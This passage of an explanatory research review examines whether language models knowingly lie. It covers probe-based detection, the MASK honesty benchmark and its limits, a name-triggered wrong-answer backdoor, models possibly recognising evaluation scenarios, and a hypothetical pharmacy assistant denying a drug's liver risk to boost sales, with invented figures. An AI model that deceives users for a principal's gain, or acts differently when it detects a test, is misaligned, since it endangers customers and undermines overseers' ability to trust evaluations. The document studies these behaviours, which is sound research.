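| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-2 XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT-2 XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe and the query rarely contradicted each other confidently on BoolQ and SciQ. On SciQ, averaging the two worked better than using the probe alone, even though the probe was better than the query, so the model's output must have contained some information that the probe missed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe shows what the model believes and the output shows only what it chooses to say.

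CREAK was the only collection with a significant number of confident contradictions. But the probe also made many errors there, and two unreliable methods will sometimes contradict each other by chance. Suppose a probe is confident and right on half the questions, and a model is confident and wrong on 30% of them. If the two are unrelated, 15% of all questions will look like deception.

GPT-J's score of 50.4% on CREAK also suggests a misplaced cut-off, as with the small model that always answered YES. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt for each collection, and they thought better prompts would probably change the results, especially on CREAK.

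The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled answers. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers too, its output beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

Liu and colleagues caution that a confident contradiction is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another. Deception between people also involves ideas about what the other person thinks, and the researchers did not see the ability to form such ideas in the models they studied.

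### Simpler explanations in current models

Current models can reason about what other people think, so Liu and colleagues' last point is now much weaker. But the models' abilities also allow other explanations, several of which Smith and colleagues describe.

A model can give wrong answers by reflex. For example, researchers can train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues think such a model has probably learned a response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

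A model may also give an answer it knows is wrong because it is following an instruction. In one test, a user told Gemma 3 27B that the right answer to a biology question would help build a weapon, and that it must reply with a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Since a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to say this, it seems to have been looking for a way to refuse in one letter.

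Role-play is the hardest explanation to exclude, because models readily treat a description of a situation as a part to play, and saying something false as part of a role isn't lying.

The researcher can test each of these explanations in the pharmacy.

| Explanation | What the researcher would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The assistant says no to every question about risk | It denies true and false risks equally often |
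| The pharmacy's prompt changed its belief | It treats the drug as harmless on the pharmacist's form too |
| It is following an instruction | The denials stop when the researcher deletes a line about reassuring customers |
| It is playing a part | It corrects itself when somebody tells it to stop role-playing |
| It has a reflex | The denials follow a particular phrase, whatever the customer knows |

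A result can rule out one explanation without ruling out the others. For example, if the assistant requests a liver test while denying the risk, its belief probably hasn't changed, but it could still be following an instruction to reassure customers. In that case, the pharmacy is trying to mislead the customer, and the model is at least helping it do so.

### A reason to mislead

The best-known test of whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure is a set of 1,500 scenarios that Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, gave to 30 models. MASK uses written answers instead of likelihoods and works as follows:

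1. Ask the model a neutral question three times, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths.
2. For yes-or-no claims, ask two related questions. If the answers don't fit together, record that the model has no belief.
3. In a separate conversation, give the model a situation that makes a false answer tempting, for example by having it write a press statement for a company with something to hide.
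4. Have another language model extract the claim from each answer, and compare the claims.

If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral one, MASK counts it as a lie, whether or not the neutral answer was true. A model with false beliefs can therefore count as honest. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

Among ten models with reported rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the fewest scenarios (26.6%) and Grok 2 in the most (63.0%). Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more, and the rank correlation between computing power and honesty was −0.60.

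Later models have done much better, though not uniformly. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page gives an honesty score, the percentage of scenarios in which a model doesn't lie. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 95.3%. The highest scores were about 96%. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%, compared with about 45% for Code World Model.

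The link between capability and lying is now unclear. *Smarter Models Lie Less* compared leaderboard scores with three tests of ability and found positive correlations of 0.15, 0.47 and 0.52, although the smallest could be due to chance. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews results for seven newer models. Most fit the original trend or lie more than it predicts, but two are far more honest. This suggests that honesty under pressure depends heavily on how developers train a model, and that a more capable model doesn't have to lie more.

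The scores may also make newer models look more honest than they are. The MASK scenarios were tested on a set of models from 2024 to find prompts that made those models lie, and nobody tuned the prompts against later models. MASK also counts a response as not lying when the model avoids the question or has no consistent belief, and between 25% and 35% of responses on the leaderboard fall into one of these groups. It doesn't measure misleading by omission, so an assistant that changed the subject whenever a customer mentioned liver failure would get a perfect score.

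### How far MASK supports the stronger claims

MASK provides good evidence that models often know an answer and fail to give it. The researchers ask a model about the same claim several times, and the false answers appear when they add pressure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) supports this. Changing Llama 3.3 70B's activations in a direction associated with honesty raised its score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%.

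The evidence that models mean to mislead is weaker. Ren and colleagues include an intention to make somebody believe the falsehood in their definition of a lie, but they build that intention into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each answer. In most categories, 15% to 25% of the prompts directly ask the model to take a position it doesn't believe, as do about half of those in the disinformation category. A model that complies with such a prompt is like a speechwriter who drafts a false speech on request, who may be doing something wrong but isn't lying to the client.

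MASK also measures the belief and the false answer in separate conversations. In 27% of the leaderboard's scenarios, it doesn't measure the belief, because the prompt states the fact and the researchers assume that the model accepts it. Smith and colleagues object to one of these scenarios, in which the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. Only the agent knows about an incident there, and the building's regular power cuts would explain any gaps in the security records. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, beginning "I snap to attention", and assured the President that the documents were safe. MASK would count this as a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation.

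They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who wrote each prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK prompts, but seldom for real prompts from software developers. If models recognise the scenarios as tests, a high score might not reflect how they behave with real customers.

After GPT-4o answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it whether what it had said was true, using a question meant to release it from its role. Its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases labeled honest or lying. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could tell that its answers were false. But it doesn't show whether GPT-4o was lying or playing a role, because a model that had been playing a role would also admit afterward that its answers weren't true.

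### From error to concealment in the pharmacy

Smith and colleagues reserve "strategic deception" for cases where somebody acts because of the effect on another's beliefs. They contrast a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner thinks. One test is whether it stops whining when the owner is obviously sceptical.

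The researcher can do the same with the assistant by varying both its reason to mislead and its chance of succeeding. In half of the conversations, the system prompt mentions that the pharmacy judges the assistant by its sales. In half of each group, the customer says they have read the regulator's report on the painkiller, without revealing what it found. No prompt tells the assistant to deny the risk. The table gives invented percentages of conversations in which the assistant says the drug can't cause liver failure.

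| | Ordinary customer | Customer who has read the report |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by sales | 70 | 8 |
| No mention of sales | 6 | 5 |

Mentioning sales adds 64 percentage points with the ordinary customer and only 3 with the informed one. One would expect this 61-point difference from a model that denies the risk when the denial is likely to work. If the assistant were merely mistaken about the drug, all four numbers would be about the same. If any mention of sales triggered the denial automatically, both numbers in the top row would be high.

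Role-play could still produce this pattern, since a model playing a crooked salesman well would also avoid lying to someone who had read the report. The researcher could make role-play less likely by running the test in the pharmacy's real software, with real forms and orders. The researcher could also ask about a rival's harmless painkiller. If the assistant invents risks for the rival's drug and denies the real risks of the pharmacy's own, both answers serve the pharmacy's interests, and a single false belief about one drug could not explain them both.

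Together with the liver test on the pharmacist's form, these results would justify saying that the model withholds the answer to mislead. The original score of 80% would then be some of the less important evidence. If the denials were equally common in all four cells, the researcher couldn't conclude that the model was honest, because a model trained to hide a fact from everyone would produce the same table.

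### Should anyone say "knows" and "lies"?

Some researchers think these words mislead even when the measurements are sound. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks and say they don't mean to attribute intention to the models. Villuri and colleagues likewise use "concealed" without implying a wish to hide anything. Readers who see such words in a headline will probably miss the qualification.

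There are also reasons to doubt that the words fit models as well as they fit people or animals. Smith and colleagues explain that we can usually work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we have a fair idea of what it wants. We know much less about what a model wants, if it wants anything. The assistant's denial fits equally well with a model that thinks the painkiller is harmless and wants to help, or one that knows about the danger and wants to make a sale. A model's beliefs also change more easily with the context than a person's do. In a plain conversation, a model only produces text, so it has no separate actions that we could compare with what it says.

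Smith and colleagues still describe models as having beliefs. They take the interpretationist view, which ties belief to predictable behaviour. Programmers already rely on this view when they say that Gemini is confused because it thinks they are using a different software tool, then fix the problem by naming the right tool in the prompt. Smith and colleagues add that the worry about scheming AI is about what models believe and want, so researchers can't study scheming without such terms.

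Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence for this side. They argue that categories such as deception are useful only if the beliefs researchers can elicit from models predict what the models do, and they found that these beliefs do predict behaviour for the most capable models in their three domains. They concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also warn against assuming that models form or revise beliefs the way people do.

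The case for using the words "knows" and "lies" is stronger where they predict behaviour, provided that researchers judge each claim separately. If the model knows that the painkiller can cause liver failure, it should recommend liver tests and avoid the drug for patients with liver disease, and researchers can check both. If it lies about the risk, they should see the pattern in the sales table. A belief score alone is weak support for either prediction, so a researcher with only the score should say that the model ranks "yes" above "no" on this question.

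Whether we say the assistant is mistaken or lying also affects what the pharmacy does next. If it is mistaken, adding the regulator's findings to its prompt should correct its answers. If it is lying, it already has that information, and the pharmacy would do better to stop judging it by sales.
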